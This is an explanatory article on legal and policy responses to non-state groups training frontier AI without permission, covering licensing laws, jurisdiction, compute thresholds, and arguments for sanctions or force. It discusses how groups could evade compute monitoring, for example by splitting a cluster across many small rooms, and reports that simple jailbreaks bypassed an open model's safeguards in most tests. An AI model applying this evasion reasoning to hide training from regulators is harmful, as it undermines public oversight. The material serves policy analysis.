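# Legal Responses to Unauthorised Frontier AI Development by Non-State Groups

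## What counts as unauthorised frontier AI development

Unauthorised frontier AI development means building one of the most capable AI systems of its time without the permission that a law, government order or proposed treaty requires. Most AI regulation assumes that the developer is a company officials can contact, with an address, customers and a bank account. A private group may have none of these, or may have them and ignore the officials. States would then have to work out what the law allows them to do, with possible responses ranging from fines and chip controls to sabotage and armed force.

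Concern about non-state groups developing frontier AI usually accompanies concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists and other non-state groups. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep advanced chips away from "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. The term covers both private groups and governments, which international law treats very differently.

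### Frontier systems and non-state groups

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system whose capabilities are at or near the highest that exist at the time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives much the same definition and adds that this makes the term a moving benchmark, since a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary next year.

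Legislators need a firmer test, so they tend to use the amount of computation that goes into training, the stage at which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters on large amounts of data. This is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. New York's RAISE Act, in JD Supra's summary of the version first enacted, applies to large developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covers smaller models trained on the output of such a model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, and the EU's AI Office can add models below that threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis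 and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

These limits differ by a factor of a hundred, and real models fall between them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is over the limit in their draft and under both limits in enacted law.

In the United States, by contrast, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director this power. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)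 points out, so a private group could not tell from the order whether its model qualified and would have to ask.

A non-state group is any company, collective, criminal group or armed group that is not an organ of a state. Ministries, armies and police forces are state organs, but a company usually does not become one just because a government owns shares in it, though some cases are hard to classify.

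### Three senses of "unauthorised"

Strictly, "unauthorised" development means that a developer has broken a law in force. For example, California's SB 53 has imposed safety and transparency duties on frontier developers since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review, and a developer that ignored them would be acting unlawfully. A group that trained a model on smuggled chips would also be breaking the law, but the offence would be the smuggling, and the training itself may be legal.

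People use "unauthorised" more loosely for a developer that turns down a government request or stays out of a voluntary scheme. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the US government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A company that declines commits no offence, but the Congressional Research Service noted that refusals by major developers could leave gaps. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had excluded open models from the scheme and had designed it around cooperation with developers, not around laboratories in adversary states.

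Some development would breach a ban that has been proposed but not adopted. Examples of such bans are the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described the bill as in effect a permit system. A group that trained a model contrary to both texts before either was adopted would not violate them. If legislators later adopted the ban, the ordinary rule against retroactive punishment would still protect the group for what it had already done.

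A state's options depend on whether a developer has broken an existing law. Prosecutors can act only if it has, but diplomats and procurement officers can also put pressure on a company that has only been unhelpful. A state cannot enforce a ban that is still a proposal, however dangerous the project may be.

### Does any state require a licence to train a model?

Not in the places where most frontier work happens, as of early December 2026, although China comes close.

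In the United States, section 3(c) of the June order bars reading its frontier-model provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. A commentator at the legal website Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway. The government has nonetheless intervened in model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it waited until July for clearance to launch widely. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing.

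That name seems fair, but the government controlled only the release of models. Officials stepped in when a finished model had reached the public or was about to. They would have no such occasion to step in if a group trained a model and never released it.

European law mostly requires disclosure. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that developers must reveal how their models work and what data they used, and that those with particularly advanced models must also document their safety measures. From 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*, New York will similarly require developers to publish a safety framework, provide disclosure statements, and report serious incidents within 72 hours or less. Developers can meet all of these requirements without getting permission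 to start a training run.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee listed several gaps, including weak controls on training and the lack of any power to halt a deployment.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services to the public but not research. Its newer controls also concern the release and export of AI technology. ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, days after Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies.

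The exception is a set of ethics-review measures that ten Chinese agencies issued in April 2026. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, anyone planning AI research in China that may pose ethical risks, such as risks to public order or to life and health, must first apply for review. The application must cover the algorithms, data, funding and emergency plan. It goes to an ethics committee within the developer's organisation, which has 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it. People who belong to no organisation must use an outside service centre. For activities on a special government list, the authorities then convene experts to check the committee's opinion. A committee may also suspend or end a project after approving it.

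This requires permission before development, so a group in China that developed without it would be acting without authorisation in the strict sense. It is an unusual licence, though, because the developer's own committee makes the first decision, and the requirement is triggered by ethical risk rather than a threshold of computing power or capability.

### Four kinds of group

A company that defies its regulator is the easiest case for the law because it has directors, property and a country of incorporation. A court can fine it, order it to stop, and seize its assets if it refuses. The company has a right to contest these measures, and some of its reasons for defying the regulator may prove legally sound.

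A collective of volunteers in fifteen countries might share code and rent computers wherever they are cheap. Such a group may have no legal entity to sue. Each member is subject to the law where they live, and each government sees only part of the project, a part that may be lawful in most of those countries. Ordering one member to stop does little to stop the others.

Criminal and terrorist groups differ from other groups because the law already allows action against them for what they do or plan besides training models. Police can investigate a gang for fraud or extortion, and banks can freeze the funds of a listed terrorist organisation, without anyone needing to prove that training a model is an offence. These powers do not extend to people whose only unusual activity is machine learning, even if someone calls them terrorists.

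A state that shelters the group may also be responsible. If the government instructs or controls the developers, international law may treat their conduct as the state's own (lawyers call this attribution), and other states can then hold that government responsible. If the government merely tolerates the developers, their conduct remains private, but the government may be failing in its duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to others from its territory. Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a government controls the developers or only tolerates them.

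A project can also change type over time. A company that loses its licence might move its staff abroad and continue as a loose collective, which a new host might later fund.

### The warehouse case

A hypothetical example makes these distinctions easier to test. Forty people of several nationalities run a computing cluster in a warehouse in state B. Its capacity is 2,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 989 trillion operations a second. They are training a model they hope will reach the frontier. State B has no AI licensing law and has taken no action, though it knows of the warehouse. State A forbids such training and fears the result.

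Scher and colleagues priced sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the hardware would cost more than $60 million, a large sum for forty people but not for a large firm. Assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is typical, the cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁵ in about five months, and would need four years to reach 10²⁶. The group would therefore breach the draft treaty within a month, if it were in force, but stay below New York's threshold for years.

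They most resemble the collective, except that they share a building. State B's inaction does not make them its agents. The facts include no attack, stolen chips or order from B's government, any of which could change the legal answer.

### Whose law reaches the warehouse

International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. Treaties bind the states that join them. Custom consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both apply mostly to states. Non-state groups cannot join treaties, and international law affects them mostly through the national laws that governments pass to implement it.

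The most important treaty here is the United Nations Charter of 1945, to which nearly every state belongs. Article 2(4) forbids states to use force against one another. The two exceptions are force that the UN Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51 if an armed attack occurs. A's fear of what the model might do does not, on its face, fall under either exception.

Without using force, A can try to apply its own law, but it needs a recognised ground for doing so. The strongest ground is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so territory gives B full authority over the warehouse and gives A none. Many states also apply their law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home, but in this case the harm has not happened.

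The next ground for jurisdiction is nationality. A state may bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so if six of the forty are citizens of A, A can make it a crime for those six to take part. This ground does not cover the other thirty-four. Some states also claim authority over crimes committed against their citizens abroad, but only where one of their citizens is a victim.

The third ground is the protection of a state's own security. It lets a state punish foreigners for certain acts abroad that strike at its essential interests, and the standard examples are counterfeiting its currency, forging its passports and spying on it. A would argue that a dangerous AI system threatens it more than any forged banknote could. The obvious reply is that counterfeiters aim at the state whose money they copy, while the people in the warehouse may not be thinking about A at all. No settled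 practice answers the question for AI training, and if A's reading prevailed, any government could outlaw foreign research that it found alarming. (Universal jurisdiction, which lets every state try a few crimes such as piracy, does not cover AI development.)

States are already testing how far their AI law can reach. In October, the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and sanction those that refuse. Smith (2026) criticised the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. A foreign developer could come within the bill because a British energy company or data centre uses its model. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).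 This basis for jurisdiction suits firms with British customers, but not the warehouse, which has no customers.

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So even if one of the grounds holds and A can declare all forty people criminals, it may not send police to the warehouse without B's consent. Extradition is unlikely to work, because extradition treaties commonly require the conduct to be a crime in both states, and B has no such law. Acting alone, A can only wait and arrest any of the forty who enter its territory.

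## Whether a private group could build a frontier system, and who would notice

The group in the warehouse could not match today's frontier by training a model from scratch. In five months it could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the leading models of 2023. It could get much closer to the current frontier by downloading another developer's trained model. Its chance of going unnoticed depends mostly on how many chips it keeps in one place.

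### How long training takes

A group needs chips, power, skilled people and good algorithms. The chips determine how long a training run takes:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × rated operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Sixteen H100s have a combined rated speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, and five years at 40 per cent utilisation.

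The table applies the formula to three clusters at 40 per cent utilisation. Its last column is the size of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That run produced xAI's Grok 4 model and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100s | Price of the chips (2025) | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
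| 2,000 (the warehouse) | $62 million | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 146 days | 20 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 146 days |

Repeating the Grok 4 run in five months would take about 100,000 H100s and $3 billion, not counting buildings and networking. Few private groups other than large companies have that much money.

These times are for chips using 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a group able to train that way could halve the times. Scher and colleagues also estimate two years for sixteen chips, but they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives the same speed as 16-bit numbers at full utilisation.

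Training for longer would not help much. Epoch AI estimates that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier runs would grow about 600-fold in the four years the warehouse needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has also studied how long a run is worth continuing, since a rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake it.

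Electricity is a smaller obstacle. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips in the warehouse need 1.4 megawatts, and perhaps 3 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the cooling, which a factory may also use. A cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and a group could not get that much power without the grid operator knowing.

### Algorithms and people

Better algorithms let a group do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about three and a half years after Grok 4, training an equally capable model would take only 10²⁵ FLOP, which the warehouse could supply. The new model would no longer be a frontier system, but it could still do whatever made the original dangerous. Defenders would also have better models by then.

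Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress. But companies keep some of their best methods secret, so an outside group may lag behind the trend.

Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributor lists of several well-known models that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier work. According to a 2025 interview they cite, David Luan, the head of an Amazon research laboratory, would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. The papers on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and DeepSeek-V3 list 168 and 199 authors respectively. Forty people would be a small team by comparison, though some of those authors probably had minor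 roles.

Many more people could attempt something less ambitious, such as modifying an existing model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A government might track a few hundred leading researchers, but it could not track everyone able to modify a model.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach the lower limit, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. The upper limit is just below the compute used for models that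 were near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and leaves a margin for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could forbid people to modify them heavily.

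The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and the warehouse holds 125 times that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Few individuals own that many, and a group that stayed within the limit would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, even on optimistic assumptions. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

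The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that fixed limits also go out of date, and suggest adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. A legislature would struggle to do that every few months, so in practice some other official body would need the power to change the limit.

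### Starting from someone else's model

The cheapest route is to skip most of the training by starting with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and train further. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date on which a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six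 to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Even the longest of these delays is short for a group that could not train such a model itself within a decade.

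A group can get advanced cyber capabilities by downloading GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found strong hacking ability in its own tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one test the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

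A law against unauthorised training would not apply to a group that only runs a downloaded model, but it could apply if the group trained the model further. The warehouse could use the draft treaty's whole allowance of 10²³ FLOP in about a day and a half, and sixteen H100s could do so in six months. Memory also limits small groups. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reported from Moonshot's announcement that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2,800 gigabytes, more than twice what sixteen H100s can hold in their own memory, and training a model takes several times more memory than running it. The warehouse has 160,000 gigabytes.

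A group that stole a closed model's weights would get the model without the delay. A file the size of Kimi K3 fits on a single hard disk, and the group would avoid the entire cost of training. Theft is already a crime in most places, so police would not need an AI law to act. But chip monitoring would not reveal the theft, and the company that owned the model would have to notice and report it.

### Rented chips and scattered chips

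A group would not need to own any hardware. Some of the largest developers rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At $2 an hour, a plausible price in 2025, that comes to $14 million, less than a quarter of what the warehouse's chips cost. The group would also have no cluster for police to seize, but it would have to give the cloud company a name and a means of payment.

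A group could also split the training across several sites connected by the internet. Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange data constantly over very fast links, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed record of the changes, which an ordinary internet connection can carry.

Public runs of this kind are growing but remain far below the frontier. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of text) by volunteers' computers on several continents. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 the Templar project described Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, as the largest run of its kind yet. By the same rule it took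 nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit and a thousandth of the figure for Grok 4.

The draft treaty would restrict research on such methods, and it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are. This would be difficult to enforce, because the warehouse group could divide its chips among 125 rooms, with sixteen in each. The chips in one room would draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars. An inspector who entered one room would find a cluster of legal size, even though the whole network violated the treaty.

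### What outsiders can detect

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, authorities have ten days from the treaty's start to find clusters of more than 1,000 chips, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. If training in the warehouse started on the first day, it would cross the 10²⁴ limit on the fifteenth.

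Sales records are a good place to start, because Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them. The records show who first bought the chips, but not who holds them after resale or smuggling. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the low figure would be enough for fifty clusters of 2,000 chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register that would track each chip from owner to owner, but no such register exists. National totals are too coarse to reveal individual clusters. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The remainder is enough for a great many clusters of 2,000 chips elsewhere.

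Owning chips is also weak evidence of how they are used. Epoch AI says that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI, so a buyer of 2,000 chips might be a bank or a university.

Satellite images can reveal sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size, substations and heat. Outside researchers can sometimes estimate a large site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report that put Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. From above, the warehouse would look like any other industrial building with a lot of cooling equipment.

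Electricity records have a similar limit. They can expose a large data centre disguised as something else, so Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminium smelters. But the researchers do not rely on power monitoring to find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, and the warehouse's cluster is not much larger. High consumption can show that equipment is running, but many businesses use 3 megawatts, so that level of use would not by itself reveal AI development.

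Cloud companies know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. They may also be able to tell training from the ordinary use of a finished model, because training currently requires much more communication between chips. They may not know what the model is for, and if a customer divides the work among several companies, each sees only part of it. None of this helps detect training in the warehouse, because its owners don't rent computing from a cloud company.

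Informants can explain what a project is for. Besides developers, a data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, any of whom might talk. A developer could hand over the training code and say how far the run had got. But an informant may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a supplier may know only that someone ordered a lot of cooling equipment. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer them asylum, which might encourage more people to come forward.

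If the group releases its finished model, that is also evidence, but outsiders may have to guess how much computation went into it. Epoch AI has had to estimate this from benchmark scores when developers disclosed too little. Smaller models often go uncounted. The true number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times what Epoch AI projects from the notable models in its database.

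Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips. They admit that their system might miss a few people working on a different approach to machine intelligence with commonly available hardware. If such an approach worked, limits on chips and FLOP would not stop it.

### Proving what the chips are doing

State A could probably establish that the warehouse contains many chips and that they are running. It could not tell from outside whether they were training a general-purpose model, running a downloaded one or simulating proteins. It also could not tell how far a training run had progressed. State B could find out by sending officials with a warrant, but A would need B's consent or a treaty that allowed inspections.

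Every legal response depends on evidence about the project. A prosecutor who charges someone with illegal training has to prove that the training took place and, if the law sets a FLOP threshold, how much compute it used. A government that wants to justify sabotage or force has to show that the project is dangerous enough to warrant it. The draft treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove the developers' intentions, though they would still have to prove the size of the run.

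International courts make some allowance for a state that cannot collect evidence on another state's territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the area. The court added that any inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt. Sales records and an electricity bill would not meet that standard for the warehouse, so A would probably need information from one of the forty.

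## The case for treating such groups as threats or criminals, and the case against

A government can treat a private AI project as a threat, a crime or both, but each response needs its own justification. Police may stop someone who unknowingly carries a bomb onto a bus, because the bomb is dangerous whatever the carrier knows, but a court would have to find fault before punishing the carrier. Similarly, a security argument against private developers can apply to well-meaning people, while a criminal case depends on what they knew and whether they had any right to take the risk.

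### The security argument

The case for treating these groups as threats or criminals begins with the claim that a disaster started anywhere could reach everyone. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so anyone who built it would endanger people in every country. Hendrycks and colleagues add that less capable systems could also be dangerous. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With help from AI, a similar group might make a pathogen, which would spread by itself. Defenders would be at a disadvantage, because cures take time to develop and the software in power and water systems can go unpatched for years. If this is right, no country can protect itself by regulating only its own developers.

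The next step in the argument is that some groups cannot be deterred. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They consider terrorists too unpredictable for this and would instead deny them chips and powerful models. Deterrence works only on people who respond to incentives, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, and a cult that wants mass death may not. A company with shareholders does respond, and so would most of the forty people in the warehouse, who presumably do not want to go to prison. A harder case is a group convinced that its model will make it too powerful to punish. This step therefore supports keeping chips from some groups, but not treating every private developer as a terrorist.

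Finally, governments that wait for proof may act too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Miotti adds that monitoring may soon stop working, since it depends on AI development needing large, visible data centres.

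These are good reasons to set limits early, but they do not show that any particular project is close to disaster. The expert estimates that Scher and colleagues collect do not show this either. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Both figures concern AI development as a whole, so the risk from one warehouse with the computing power of a leading 2023 project must be far smaller.

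### From the "rogue datacenter" to private groups

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

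Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause. Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) described the proposal as potentially including nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky had already denied this in a note added two days after his article, explaining that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He acknowledged that this still meant accepting some risk of nuclear war. He also conceded that treaties normally bind only their members and that attacking a non-member would be extraordinary, but he cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

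In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares keep military force as an option against a state determined to press ahead. They expect to need it rarely, because leaders who understood the danger would fear for their own lives and comply. This argument is less reassuring about private groups. A treaty's supporters have to persuade a limited number of governments, whereas anyone can start a group, and the people who join an unauthorised project will mostly be those who were not persuaded.

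The 2023 article was about countries, but Scher and colleagues extend the idea to private groups. They would allow sabotage, seizure or strikes, which they call Protective Actions, against "a State or other actor". Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The change of target matters because the people in the warehouse have no nuclear weapons, and state B's police could close the building without bombing it. A foreign airstrike becomes an option only if B cannot or will not act, and it would hit B's territory as well as the group.

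### Presuming a dangerous aim

The forty people may not be trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft treaty their intent would not matter, because unauthorised training above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

The presumption matters most in combination with the article on force, under which a member state may take Protective Action on "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Because the draft presumes that aim, credible evidence of an unauthorised run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough.

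Suppose several hospitals used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that diagnoses cancer. The treaty's technical body can exempt medical projects, so the hospitals could have trained it lawfully. If they never asked for an exemption, the draft would class them with people trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution must prove intent if the offence requires it, but some laws shift part of that burden. Several countries presume that a person caught with more than a set quantity of drugs meant to sell them, but usually let the accused show otherwise. The draft treaty provides no such opportunity. The group's intent therefore becomes irrelevant, and its actual wrong, exceeding a limit without permission, is labelled as something much worse.

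The group would not get a hearing either, because only member states can use the treaty's dispute procedure. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, reviews each Protective Action after it has begun. The council acts by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself.

National courts would be wary of copying this into criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have thought it had to presume intent. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that presumptions in criminal cases must stay within reasonable limits that take account of the stakes and preserve the rights of the defence.

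The practical defence of the presumption is that developers can easily lie about their intentions, nobody can tell what a half-trained model will become, and an honest developer can apply for approval. These are reasons to require permission and to punish people who do not get it, but they are not evidence of what an unlicensed developer was trying to build. A national law could make unlicensed training an offence in itself, with a moderate penalty, and keep the heaviest sentences for people proved to have sought superintelligence.

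### Punishing people for creating a risk

Criminal law can punish people for creating a risk even when no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence, because the driver endangered other people without their consent and avoided harm only by luck. Supporters of criminal penalties can make the same argument about a group that risks everyone's survival.

Sober drivers also impose risks on strangers without their consent, so lack of consent cannot be the whole argument. The size of the risk, the benefits and the precautions taken also matter. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. No one can do a comparable calculation for a frontier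 model, and even Compton's limit would allow an expected 24,000 deaths among the eight billion people alive today.

Legislators require a licence for some dangerous materials instead of judging each case. US federal law makes it a crime for people to possess certain pathogens without registering, even if they only store them. Under Britain's Explosive Substances Act 1883, a person who makes or knowingly possesses explosives in suspicious circumstances commits an offence unless they can show a lawful purpose.

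Nuclear secrecy is a closer parallel to AI research because it restricts knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punishes unauthorised disclosures with fines and imprisonment. The act makes data about atomic weapons secret from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen works them out. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, want penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

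The comparisons support a licence better than they support long prison sentences. Unlike a chemist who knows what a kilogram of explosive will do, a developer does not know the worst that a new model could do. Fault is also hard to prove, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible can point to reputable scientists who agree. That defence would be harder to use for the heads of some large companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

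### Objections

Thierer, then an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks that much talk of existential risk is "threat inflation", meaning it raises more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. He argues that if developers had to prove their systems safe first, the public would lose useful products and engineers would lose the chance to learn by trial and error, as happened with nuclear power. He accepts stricter rules for particular uses, such as facial recognition by police. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives another reason for doubt. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice and insurance, organisations that make predictions about people still mostly use decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons. If dangerous AI spreads as slowly, society will have time to adapt.

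That caution has little bearing on a reckless group, which would have nobody checking its plans. Some of the danger also already exists, since anyone can download a model able to build complete cyberattacks. But evidence that a model can build a cyberattack does not establish that it could cause extinction. Scher and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10 per cent. This is a strong argument for precautions across the whole AI industry, but a weaker one against a single small project.

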